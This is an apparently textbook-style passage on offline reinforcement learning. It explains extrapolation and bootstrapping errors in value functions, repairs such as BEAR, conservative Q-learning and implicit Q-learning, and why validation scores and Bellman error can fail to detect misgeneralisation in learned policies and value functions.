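If an action never appears in the data, there are no returns from which to estimate its value. In the three-square corridor, if the data come from an agent that always moves down, the table's entry for moving up from $s_2$ keeps its initial value. If that value is 3 and every other entry starts at 0, the target for moving down from $s_1$ becomes $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, although the correct value is 0.81. A thousand more episodes from the same agent would not change this target. An agent that acts greedily on this table moves down from $s_1$ and up from $s_2$, so it goes back and forth forever and earns no reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same problem with randomly initialised tables.

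A fitted function can fail in the same way, even though it has no untouched entries. Suppose a machine has a throttle setting $a$ between 0 and 1, and the true value of a setting is $a(1-a)$. Past operators used settings spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. With unlimited data from that range, the best-fitting straight line is about $0.6a + 0.027$, and its typical error within the range is only 0.012. But the line keeps rising, so an agent that maximises it chooses full throttle, where the line gives 0.63 and the true value is 0. More data from the same operators would only make the estimate of this line more precise. A curve could fit the covered range better, but the data would still not determine its shape beyond 0.4.

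So bias from sampling noise shrinks with more data of the same kind, but bias from extrapolation may not. Double Q-learning also helps less with extrapolation, because two lines fitted to the same operators' records would both overrate full throttle. Durkin and colleagues say that double Q-learning, very large datasets and target networks (slowly updated copies of the network that supply the targets) reduce overestimation only slightly in offline learning.

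Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how such errors spread. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate after round $k$ and the true optimal value. Let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between that estimate and its exact target, which the algorithm computes from the previous round's estimates. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

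The error at one point is at most the new fitting error there plus the discounted value of the largest error among the next actions. In the corridor, the trained estimate for moving down from $s_1$ exactly matches its target, so $\delta$ is 0 there. But the estimate for moving up from $s_2$ is 3 instead of 0.73, an error of 2.27. The error at $s_1$ can therefore be at most 2.04, and it is actually 1.89.

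Bootstrapping has thus spread an error from an action outside the data to one inside it. After more rounds, a value function that began by misgeneralising can be wrong on the training distribution too, even though it matches its targets there.

### The HalfCheetah experiment

Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running. They trained soft actor-critic offline on transitions recorded from an expert policy. The agent's returns were negative, but the critic's average value estimates were so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale.

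The return improves at first and then falls sharply as training continues. Larger datasets did not fix the problem, and Levine and colleagues conclude that this "unlearning" effect is distinct from ordinary statistical overfitting, although the learning curve looks similar. The targets become increasingly wrong during training, and the whole value function degrades.

The dataset is large enough that sampling noise is probably not the main cause, but its size alone doesn't show that unseen actions are. Better evidence comes from comparing kinds of data. An ordinary actor-critic method often did well on data from a random policy but failed on data from a near-optimal one, which strongly suggests that the quality of the recorded behaviour isn't what matters most. A random policy tries every action, so the critic has evidence about all of them, while expert data contain few examples of mistakes.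 The two datasets also cover different states, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of actions, but action coverage is the simplest explanation.

Extrapolation does not explain every failure of this kind. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a simulated fish, extra updates hurt performance even though the critic's preference for unfamiliar actions hardly changed. TD-overfitting can also arise from interference between familiar states. Geng, Li and colleagues argue in *Effective Offline RL Needs Going Beyond Pessimism* that the usual explanation is incomplete because methods that directly address overestimation still have problems.

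### Measuring the mismatch

Theorists measure how far a learner might stray from its data with a concentrability coefficient. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner may consider, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $\mu(s)$ the share of the training data in state $s$. $P^{\pi}$ stands for one step under policy $\pi$. Kumar and colleagues assume that for each number of steps $k$ there is a number $c(k)$ such that, for every state and every choice of $k$ policies from $\Pi$,

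$$\rho_0 P^{\pi_1} P^{\pi_2} \cdots P^{\pi_k}(s) \le c(k)\,\mu(s).$$

No combination of these policies makes a state more than $c(k)$ times as common after $k$ steps as it is in the data. If a robot is at a certain doorway in 1% of its records, and some policy in $\Pi$ reaches that doorway after 20 steps with probability 50%, then $c(20)$ is at least 50. If the doorway never appears in the records, $c(20)$ is infinite.

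The coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers over all $k$:

$$C(\Pi) = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\gamma^{k-1} c(k).$$

It equals 1, its smallest possible value, when the data come from a single policy and $\Pi$ contains only that policy. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the expected gap between the value of the learned policy and the optimal value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right].$$

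Here $\delta$ is an upper limit on the fitting error in any round, averaged over states in the data and over the actions of whichever policy in $\Pi$ gives the largest error. $C(\Pi)$ therefore accounts for unfamiliar states, and $\delta$ accounts for unfamiliar actions. The last term, $\alpha(\Pi)$, accounts for the possibility that $\Pi$ does not contain the best policy.

The factor in front is 90 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is too loose to predict actual losses. It is still useful for showing that allowing more policies makes $\alpha(\Pi)$ smaller but can make $C(\Pi)$ and the fitting errors larger.

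Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off on a grid where the goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy usually heads for the bottom right. Unrestricted Q-learning spread large errors from rarely visited squares to often visited ones. Evaluating only the behaviour policy kept these errors down, but that policy goes to the wrong corner. The best results came from allowing any action that the behaviour policy took reasonably often.

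### Why acting corrects overestimates

Suppose the agent with the faulty corridor table can now act and keep learning. It moves up from $s_2$, receives no reward and arrives in $s_1$, so the estimate for moving up falls from 3 to $0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.43$. When it moves back down, the estimate at $s_1$ falls to 2.19. Each round trip reduces the faulty estimate by 19%. After six moves up it is 0.85, which is less than the 0.9 for moving down, and the agent leaves by the bottom exit. The overestimate made the agent try the action whose value was wrong, and the results corrected the error. With a fixed dataset, the agent would never have received that evidence.

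Acting corrects underestimates less reliably than overestimates. If the estimate for a good action is far too low, a greedy agent never takes it and so never discovers the error. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online methods therefore tend to be optimistic, raising their estimates where data are scarce so that the agent goes there and collects more. The same optimism would be harmful offline, because it would favour the actions with the least evidence and the agent could not test them.

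Even when an agent can act, its performance may drop sharply while it corrects its value errors. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained a HalfCheetah agent offline on medium-quality data, then let it continue learning by acting. When they updated it only on its new experience, its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. The new transitions included states and actions the critic had never been trained on, so its targets were wrong and the updates damaged a good policy. Mixing old and new data at random was more stable at first but slowed later learning.

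To address this, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how much more common each transition was in the new data than in the old, and sampled transitions in proportion to that ratio. Old transitions that resembled the agent's current behaviour were sampled more often, which gave the critic some reliable evidence near the states the agent was now visiting.

### Repairs and what they cost

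If an agent can't experiment, its designers have to stop it from relying on values that the data don't support. *SMAC* (2026) describes three common approaches: keeping the policy close to the data, restricting which actions the targets use, and lowering value estimates for unseen actions.

Keeping the policy close to the data can mean matching the behaviour policy's probabilities or just staying within the set of actions it took. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses among ten actions with equal probability. A policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence (a common measure of how much two distributions differ) of 2.3 from the behaviour policy. If the divergence is limited to 0.5, the learned policy can take the best action only about half the time, even with plenty of data on all ten. Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, approximately restricts the policy to actions that the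 behaviour policy takes with more than a small probability, and lets it choose freely among them.

They compared BEAR with an ordinary actor-critic method and with BCQ, an earlier method that keeps the policy closer to the behaviour policy's probabilities:

| Source of the data | Ordinary actor-critic | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Often good | Poor | Better than the average return in the data |
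| Partly trained policy | Well below BEAR | Often close to plain imitation | Best |
| Near-optimal policy | Fails | Good | Matches the near-optimal policy |

BEAR removed much of the damage by blocking unsupported actions, which supports both the diagnosis and the repair. Performance still sometimes fell during long training runs, however, and Kumar and colleagues suggested looking for a stopping rule based on some equivalent of validation error.

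Pessimistic methods leave the policy free but reduce its incentive to choose poorly supported actions. In the simplest form, the learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a),$$

where $\Gamma$ is larger when there is less evidence. Suppose the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ recorded returns. An action with an estimate of 0.8 from 400 returns keeps 0.75, while one with an estimate of 0.9 from four returns drops to 0.4. The agent takes the well-tested action. If the other really is worth 0.9, the agent loses 0.1 each time and never discovers it.

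Pessimism greatly reduces how much the data must cover. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), standard guarantees require data that cover every policy the learner might consider, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the others badly.

Conservative Q-learning is a widely used pessimistic method that doesn't need to count returns. As Lee and colleagues explain, it adds a penalty to the usual TD loss:

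$$\alpha_0\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha_0$ sets the strength. The first part is close to the highest estimate in the state, and the second is the average estimate for recorded actions. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 1 and two unseen actions have estimates of 1.2 and 5. The penalty is then about 4.04 times $\alpha_0$, and 96% of the downward pressure from the first part falls on the action rated 5.

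A pessimistic critic is also a safer starting point for an agent that will later learn by acting. Lee and colleagues compared a pessimistic critic with an ordinary one, using the same initial policy. The choice made little difference when the data came from a random policy. When the data came from a mixture of medium and expert policies, the agent with the ordinary critic lost its good initial policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point.

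How much pessimism hurts performance depends on why an action is missing from the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of pessimism amounts to assuming that every unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward. If rewards can go down to −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this assumption gives such an action a value of −10. That is sensible if operators avoided the action because it was dangerous, but wasteful if they never thought of it. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that how the penalty varies between actions matters more than the amount of pessimism.

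The remaining approach is never to use estimates for unseen actions. The SARSA algorithm builds its target from the value of the action the behaviour policy took next, instead of the maximum over all actions. This avoids extrapolation in the targets, but it learns the values of the behaviour policy, not of the best one. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* reports strong performance from a one-step method, which challenges the usual practice of repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy. The paper suggests that this success depends partly on favourable features of the environments and behaviour policies.

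Implicit Q-learning gets closer to the best recorded action. It fits a state value $V$ to the estimates for recorded actions, giving weight $\tau$ to errors where $V$ is too low and $1-\tau$ to errors where it is too high. If two equally common recorded actions have values of 0 and 1, the fitted value is 0.5 when $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.9 when $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the fitted value approaches the maximum over recorded actions. The algorithm never evaluates unrecorded actions, which keeps the targets within the data but does not guarantee good control. In Durkin and colleagues' reactor experiments, offline agents had trouble settling exactly on the required operating conditions and performed worse near them.

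### Is the value function the main bottleneck?

Much of this research assumes that inaccurate values are the main obstacle in offline learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They distinguished errors in the values from two problems with the policy: a poor method of deriving it from the values, and bad actions in states absent from the data. They used methods that learn the values first and the policy afterwards, so they could vary the amount of data for each separately. The study took 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

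The method of deriving the policy often mattered more than the method of learning the values. One common method, AWR, imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated values. Another, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that increases their estimated value, while penalising departures from the recorded actions. When both used values from implicit Q-learning on a simulated walking task, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method.

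Part of AWR's problem was overfitting. Its weights grow exponentially with an action's estimated advantage over the average in that state, so a transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$. A handful of transitions can dominate training. On a small maze dataset, strong weighting produced a large gap between training and validation loss.

Park and colleagues then let agents trained offline on six tasks continue learning by acting. They measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert's on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the agents themselves reached. In many of the tasks, only the error on the agents' own states fell, and that error was the best predictor of performance. This pattern is misgeneralisation in the policy rather than the value function.

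The value functions contained useful information that the policies had not learned. Park and colleagues improved performance on many tasks by adjusting each action at test time in the direction that raised its estimated value, without further training. They also found that data with wide coverage were generally more useful than data from better but narrower behaviour.

This is consistent with the HalfCheetah experiment. The three value-learning methods that Park and colleagues studied avoid using estimates for unseen actions in their targets, which removes the cause of the exploding values. Their results show that once designers fix that problem, improving the values further may not be the best use of effort. However, the choice of value-learning method mattered more in a maze with rare rewards and long, inefficient recorded routes.

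Long tasks have since brought attention back to learned values. Several of the same researchers (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*) trained agents on up to a billion transitions from difficult simulated robotics tasks. They ensured good data coverage and removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger was not enough either.

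A simpler test showed that small errors in the values accumulated through thousands of bootstrapping steps. The agent had to choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 consecutive states, and a mistake sent it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so the critic had no unseen actions to overrate. The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 rewards before bootstrapping. The two had similar TD errors, but ordinary Q-learning had much larger errors in the values themselves, and these grew with distance from the goal. Adding up several rewards before bootstrapping also helped on many of the robotics tasks, though on others, splitting the policy into a part that set subgoals and a part that pursued them was more important.

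Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) showed how value errors add up in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*. For a fixed sequence of states with no discounting and a known final value, the error in the starting state's value is exactly the sum of the gaps between each estimate and its one-step target. If these gaps are random and only weakly correlated, the typical starting error in an $H$-step task is about $\sqrt{H L}$, where $L$ is the mean squared gap. With $L = 0.01$ and $H = 1{,}000$, each gap is typically 0.1 and the starting error is about 3.2. If every gap were 0.1 in the same direction, the starting error would be 100.

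Bootstrapping less often reduces this accumulation but introduces a different error, because the recorded rewards reflect the behaviour policy's mistakes. Xu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the squared error at the start when each target adds up $n$ rewards:

$$\frac{H}{n}L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 A^2,$$

where $A$ is how much worse than the target policy's choice the recorded actions are on average. With $n = 10$ and the same $L$ and $H$ as before, the typical error falls to 1.3 if the recorded actions are worse by 0.001 on average. If they are worse by 0.01, it rises to 9.1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that, with targets of this kind, it is unclear which policy the learned values describe.

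At each step, Xu and colleagues' method continues along the recorded sequence only if the critic assigns the recorded action at least as high a value as the best of several actions sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. This outperformed methods with a fixed number of steps on the hardest long tasks they tested. Most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps, so the gain came mainly from choosing which targets to extend.

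These experiments don't share a single bottleneck, because each study removed different sources of error before measuring what was left. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls value generalisation a fundamental bottleneck for agents that have to reach many different goals. In a maze task, standard networks generalised their values too broadly under several learning algorithms, while a network with a more suitable built-in structure was much more accurate.

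*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds on Park and colleagues' work from 2024. It trains the actor only to imitate the data, and uses the critic afterwards to choose among the actions the actor proposes. This keeps errors in the critic from distorting the actor during training. But the critic can choose only from these actions, so the agent's performance is limited if good actions are missing or extremely rare in the data.

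## What a validation split can and cannot detect

Designers usually check a learned function before using it by measuring its error on a validation split. This detects overfitting well, but it can miss misgeneralisation entirely, because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data and so lack any inputs that the training data lack. Value functions are also harder to check because held-out data seldom contain the true values to compare them with.

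### What the score guarantees

Suppose a validation split contains $n$ independent examples from $P$, and the loss on each is between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the measured error $\hat{L}$ can be far from the expected error $L_P(f)$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{L} - L_P(f)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$, which is about 0.014 for 10,000 examples. If the measured error is 0.10, the expected error on $P$ is between 0.086 and 0.114, with 95% confidence. This holds for any function, regardless of its number of weights or training method.

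However, the designers must have chosen the function without using the validation data. If they instead use that data to score $K$ versions and keep the best, the 40 in the formula becomes $40K$. The margin grows slowly with $K$, from 0.020 for a hundred versions to 0.030 for a million, provided the designers fixed all the versions before scoring any of them.

Dependence between examples widens the margin much more. Suppose the 10,000 examples are positions from 67 games of Go, and the loss is the same throughout each game. The sample then has only 67 independent examples, and the margin is 0.17. Each game or level must also be entirely on one side of the split, to avoid the leakage described earlier.

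Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only $P$. D'Amour and colleagues describe validation as a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. Validation measures the gap between the sample error and $L_P$, but gives no information about the gap between $L_P$ and $L_Q$.

### Rare inputs

Suppose that inputs from some region have a probability of 0.0001 under $P$ but 0.5 in use. A function has a loss of 1 on every input in this region and 0 on all others, so $L_P$ is 0.0001 and $L_Q$ is 0.5. The probability that a validation split of 10,000 examples contains nothing from the region is

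$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

The measured error is exactly 0 more than a third of the time. Otherwise it is usually 0.0001 or 0.0002, which is too small to cause concern. With 30,000 examples, the split has a 95% chance of including at least one from the region, but the expected average error is still 0.0001. A larger split makes the bad cases easier to find by inspecting individual errors, but not by looking at the average.

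Noise makes this worse in the coin corridor. When the coin is in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 5, function B, which ignores the coin, has a squared error of about 0.024, enough to send the agent away from the coin. If 2% of the validation cases are like this, they raise the average squared error by only 0.0005, from 0.04 to 0.0405. With normally distributed noise and 10,000 cases, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.0006.

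Scoring the 200 shifted cases separately would reveal the problem, because their average would be about 0.064. But the testers would need to know which cases to separate.

### Reweighting the validation data

If testers know how the inputs in use differ from those in the validation data, they can correct the average by importance weighting. They give each example $x$ the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is its probability in use and $p(x)$ its probability under $P$. Then

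$$L_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(f,x)\big],$$

where $\ell(f,x)$ is the loss on that example. This assumes that the shift changes only how often each input occurs, not the returns that follow from it.

In the example above, inputs from the rare region have a weight of 5,000 and all others have a weight of about 0.5. The weighted estimate equals the correct value of 0.5 on average, but any single estimate is unreliable:

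| Examples from the region | Probability | Weighted estimate of $L_Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.0 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.5 or more |

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. With one example from the region, it is about 4, so the 10,000 weighted examples give about as much information as four equally weighted ones. With no examples from the region, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 10,000, its highest possible value, even though the sample has missed the region altogether.

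Tempering makes extreme weights milder by raising each weight to the power $1/T$ and then rescaling. It is one of the recommendations in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026). With $T = 5$, an input from the rare region counts about 6 times as much as any other, instead of 10,000 times. The estimate becomes stable, but its expected value is only about 0.0006, so tempering has mostly restored the original problem.

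If $P$ gives the region no probability, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. No validation example comes from the region, so the weighted average leaves out half of $Q$ and gives an error of 0 however much data there is.

In reinforcement learning, the weights can become extreme even when every action is well covered. Testers can estimate one policy's return from another's records by weighting each trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This ratio is a product with one factor per step. Suppose the recorded policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches the new policy, and its weight is about a million. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the variance of this method grows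 exponentially with the length of the task.

Weighting each state and action by how often the two policies visit it avoids the long product of per-step ratios, but requires estimating those frequencies. In one set of experiments, van der Laan and colleagues ensured some coverage by having the policy under evaluation generate about a tenth of the recorded trajectories. Tempered weights then improved the choice between value functions at every sample size. In their main tests with a simulated one-legged hopper, which lacked this guarantee, the weighted method did worse than the unweighted one. So importance weighting can help when the data cover the policy's behaviour adequately, but it cannot make up for missing coverage.

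### Equal scores, different functions

When several functions fit $P$ equally well, testers cannot tell from a validation score which one they have. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. The early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

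For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Both would fit held-out case counts from the same early weeks equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 4.5% at the peak of the second.

Neural networks can differ in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on ordinary held-out images, on digitally altered ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings:

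| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which networks would do better on pixelated ones, but those scores were so similar that even a strong correlation would have been hard to detect.

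Every network lost accuracy on pixelated images, and the average drop of 56 points was much larger than the 2.4-point spread between networks. Underspecification explains that spread but not the large drop common to all the networks. D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that arise because the training data favour the wrong solution from failures that depend on arbitrary choices in training.

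The spread also appeared among ten networks trained to detect eye disease, which again differed only in their random starting weights. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but D'Amour and colleagues estimated that sampling noise would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. In a genetics study with 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, the rank correlation between performance on British patients and on other patients was just 0.135.

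### Better predictions, worse driving

The wrong function can even get the better validation score. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies agents that learn to predict an expert's actions, and gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake when it is on. This predicts the expert's braking well in both training and held-out recordings, but the network would not brake for a pedestrian if the light was off.

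A policy that takes the previous action as input can also score well on a validation split and fail when it drives. Suppose an expert driver changes action once every 20 steps on average. A policy that always repeats the previous action is then right 95% of the time on held-out recordings. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so it never changes action.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in several simulated tasks by showing the agent its previous action. In the video game Pong, agents with this extra information had lower validation error and earned less reward. They also reproduce figures from earlier work on a realistic driving simulator, where one agent received the car's recent path and the other did not:

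| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied widely, but the other driving measures support the same conclusion. The networks had the same design, so the extra input is the most likely cause. These agents learned policies rather than value functions, but a critic could fail in the same way if an input correlates with high returns only while the expert is acting.

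To find the right policy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then tried different sets in the environment and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagreed. Both methods provide evidence that isn't in the recordings.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a standing hazard of imitation learning and notes that researchers have needed a different fix for each case. Some researchers attribute the failures to a shift in inputs caused by the agent's own actions rather than to causal confusion. The dispute makes little difference for validation, because held-out expert recordings contain neither the agent's mistakes nor the situations they lead to.

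### Why held-out values are hard to get

AlphaGo's value network was relatively easy to validate because every held-out game had a result. A held-out return is a fair but noisy test of a value function for the policy that produced the return. But if designers have only an old policy's records, they can't measure a new policy's value directly from those returns.

An obvious substitute is the Bellman equation. For a candidate $Q$ and a policy $\pi$, the Bellman error is

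$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the next action $a'$. It is zero everywhere only for the true value function. But the expectation covers every possible next state, while a record usually shows only one. Testers can compute the TD error for that one transition, and its average is the Bellman error up to a change of sign. The trouble comes from squaring it, because the average squared TD error is

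$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2] + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r + \gamma Q(s',a') \mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term depends on the candidate, so it can change which candidate looks best. Suppose an agent moves from state $s$ to $X$ or $Y$ with equal probability and no reward. Leaving $X$ then pays 1, leaving $Y$ pays 0, and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values of $s$, $X$ and $Y$ are 0.45, 1 and 0. A wrong function gives 0.45, 0.8 and 0.2. Half of all transitions start from $s$, so the average squared TD errors are:

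| Function | From $s$ | From $X$ or $Y$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.203 | 0 | 0.101 |
| Wrong | 0.073 | 0.04 | 0.056 |

The wrong function ranks higher because it understates the difference between $X$ and $Y$, so the next value varies less. More validation data would only confirm this ranking.

Testers could multiply two TD errors instead of squaring one if they had two independent next states from the same state and action. For the true function at $s$, each error is 0.45 or −0.45 with equal probability, so the product averages zero. A simulator can supply the second next state, but recorded data rarely include one. Researchers call this need for a second sample the double-sampling problem.

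### Low Bellman error, wrong values

Even an exact Bellman error can mislead. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, rewrite it in terms of the value error $\Delta$, the difference between the estimated value and the true one:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

If an estimate is too high both now and at the next step, the two errors mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a function that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. A function that is 1 too high or 1 too low at random at each point has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, which is 100 times larger even though its value errors are the same size.

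Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average absolute Bellman error is $C$ over the states and actions that the policy visits, the average absolute value error is between $C/(1+\gamma)$ and $C/(1-\gamma)$. For $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. (A constant error of 100 would not change which action looks best, but it would ruin an estimate of how much the policy will earn.)

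Even this guarantee fails if the data lack any transition that matters to the policy, because infinitely many wrong functions then have zero Bellman error on all the rest. One of them is the faulty corridor table from the discussion of offline learning, which has a value of 2.7 instead of 0.81. It would match the target exactly on every held-out transition from the same agent.

The same thing happens with neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of learning an expert policy's values in five simulated robot tasks. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make them agree. Fitted Q-evaluation computes targets from an older copy of the network, holds them fixed while it fits the new estimates, and repeats. These are the results on separate test data for a humanoid robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

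| Source of the data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | Residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Expert policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noisy version of the policy | Residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Noisy version of the policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, the method with the far lower Bellman error had over six times the value error of the other. The simulator was deterministic, so the double-sampling problem cannot explain this. Residual minimisation can lower its loss by changing the estimate for an unseen next action until it agrees with the estimate for the current action, even if both are wrong.

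Fujimoto and colleagues also found that Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated when they tested functions trained by the same algorithm, using data from the policy itself. Functions from one algorithm probably tend to have similar biases, so the cancellation affects them about equally.

### Choosing among value functions offline

One way to choose between candidate policies is to run fitted Q-evaluation on each and pick the one with the highest estimated return. But fitted Q-evaluation has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate, and different settings give different estimates. Liu and colleagues point out that an algorithm used to tune another also needs tuning.

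Their method for choosing between value functions, LSTD-Tournament, avoids squaring the TD error. It multiplies the error by a test function and averages the result, so that random variation in the next state cancels out. The other candidates serve as the test functions. The score of candidate $Q_i$ is

$$\max_k \Big|\mathbb{E}\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',a')\big)\big]\Big|,$$

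and the lowest score wins. In the example with states $s$, $X$ and $Y$, the true function scores 0, because its TD errors average zero in every state. The wrong function's estimate is 0.2 too low at $X$ and 0.2 too high at $Y$. A plain average would cancel these errors, but weighting them by the true values of 1 and 0 keeps the error at $X$ and gives a score of 0.05. The tournament therefore picks the true function, which squared TD error rejected.

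The guarantee requires the true value function to be among the candidates, and the data to cover the policy well enough to tell the candidates apart. Liu and colleagues tested the method on the simulated hopper, using candidates from versions of the simulator with different gravity or noise. The method was reliable across these tests, whereas some competing methods did well in one environment and very badly in another. When the team replaced data from the policy being evaluated with data from a very different policy, most methods got worse.

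Van der Laan and colleagues instead use the difference between two candidates as the test function. If one candidate is correct, this difference is exactly the other's error. In the same example, it gives 0.02, which is the wrong function's mean squared value error. They also subtract a penalty that limits the influence of poor candidates, because in practice none is exactly right. The table shows the average error in the estimated value of a policy after each method had chosen a candidate:

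| Method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Larger benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Candidate differences, importance-weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

The hopper results are in units of return, and the larger benchmark's results are fractions of the range of true policy values. The newer methods clearly improve on squared TD error, but poor coverage roughly triples the error of the best method. On the larger benchmark, the average error is about 0.6, so the estimates are often too inaccurate to rank policies. Some of that error must come from the candidates, since no method can choose a good candidate if none exists.

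The theoretical guarantee for the unweighted method is similarly limited, because it depends on a condition that always holds when the evaluated policy collected the data but can fail under distribution shift.

Another option is to learn a model of the environment and use it for tuning. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this even for model-free algorithms. The model has the same problem, because it also has to predict the results of actions that may be missing from the data.

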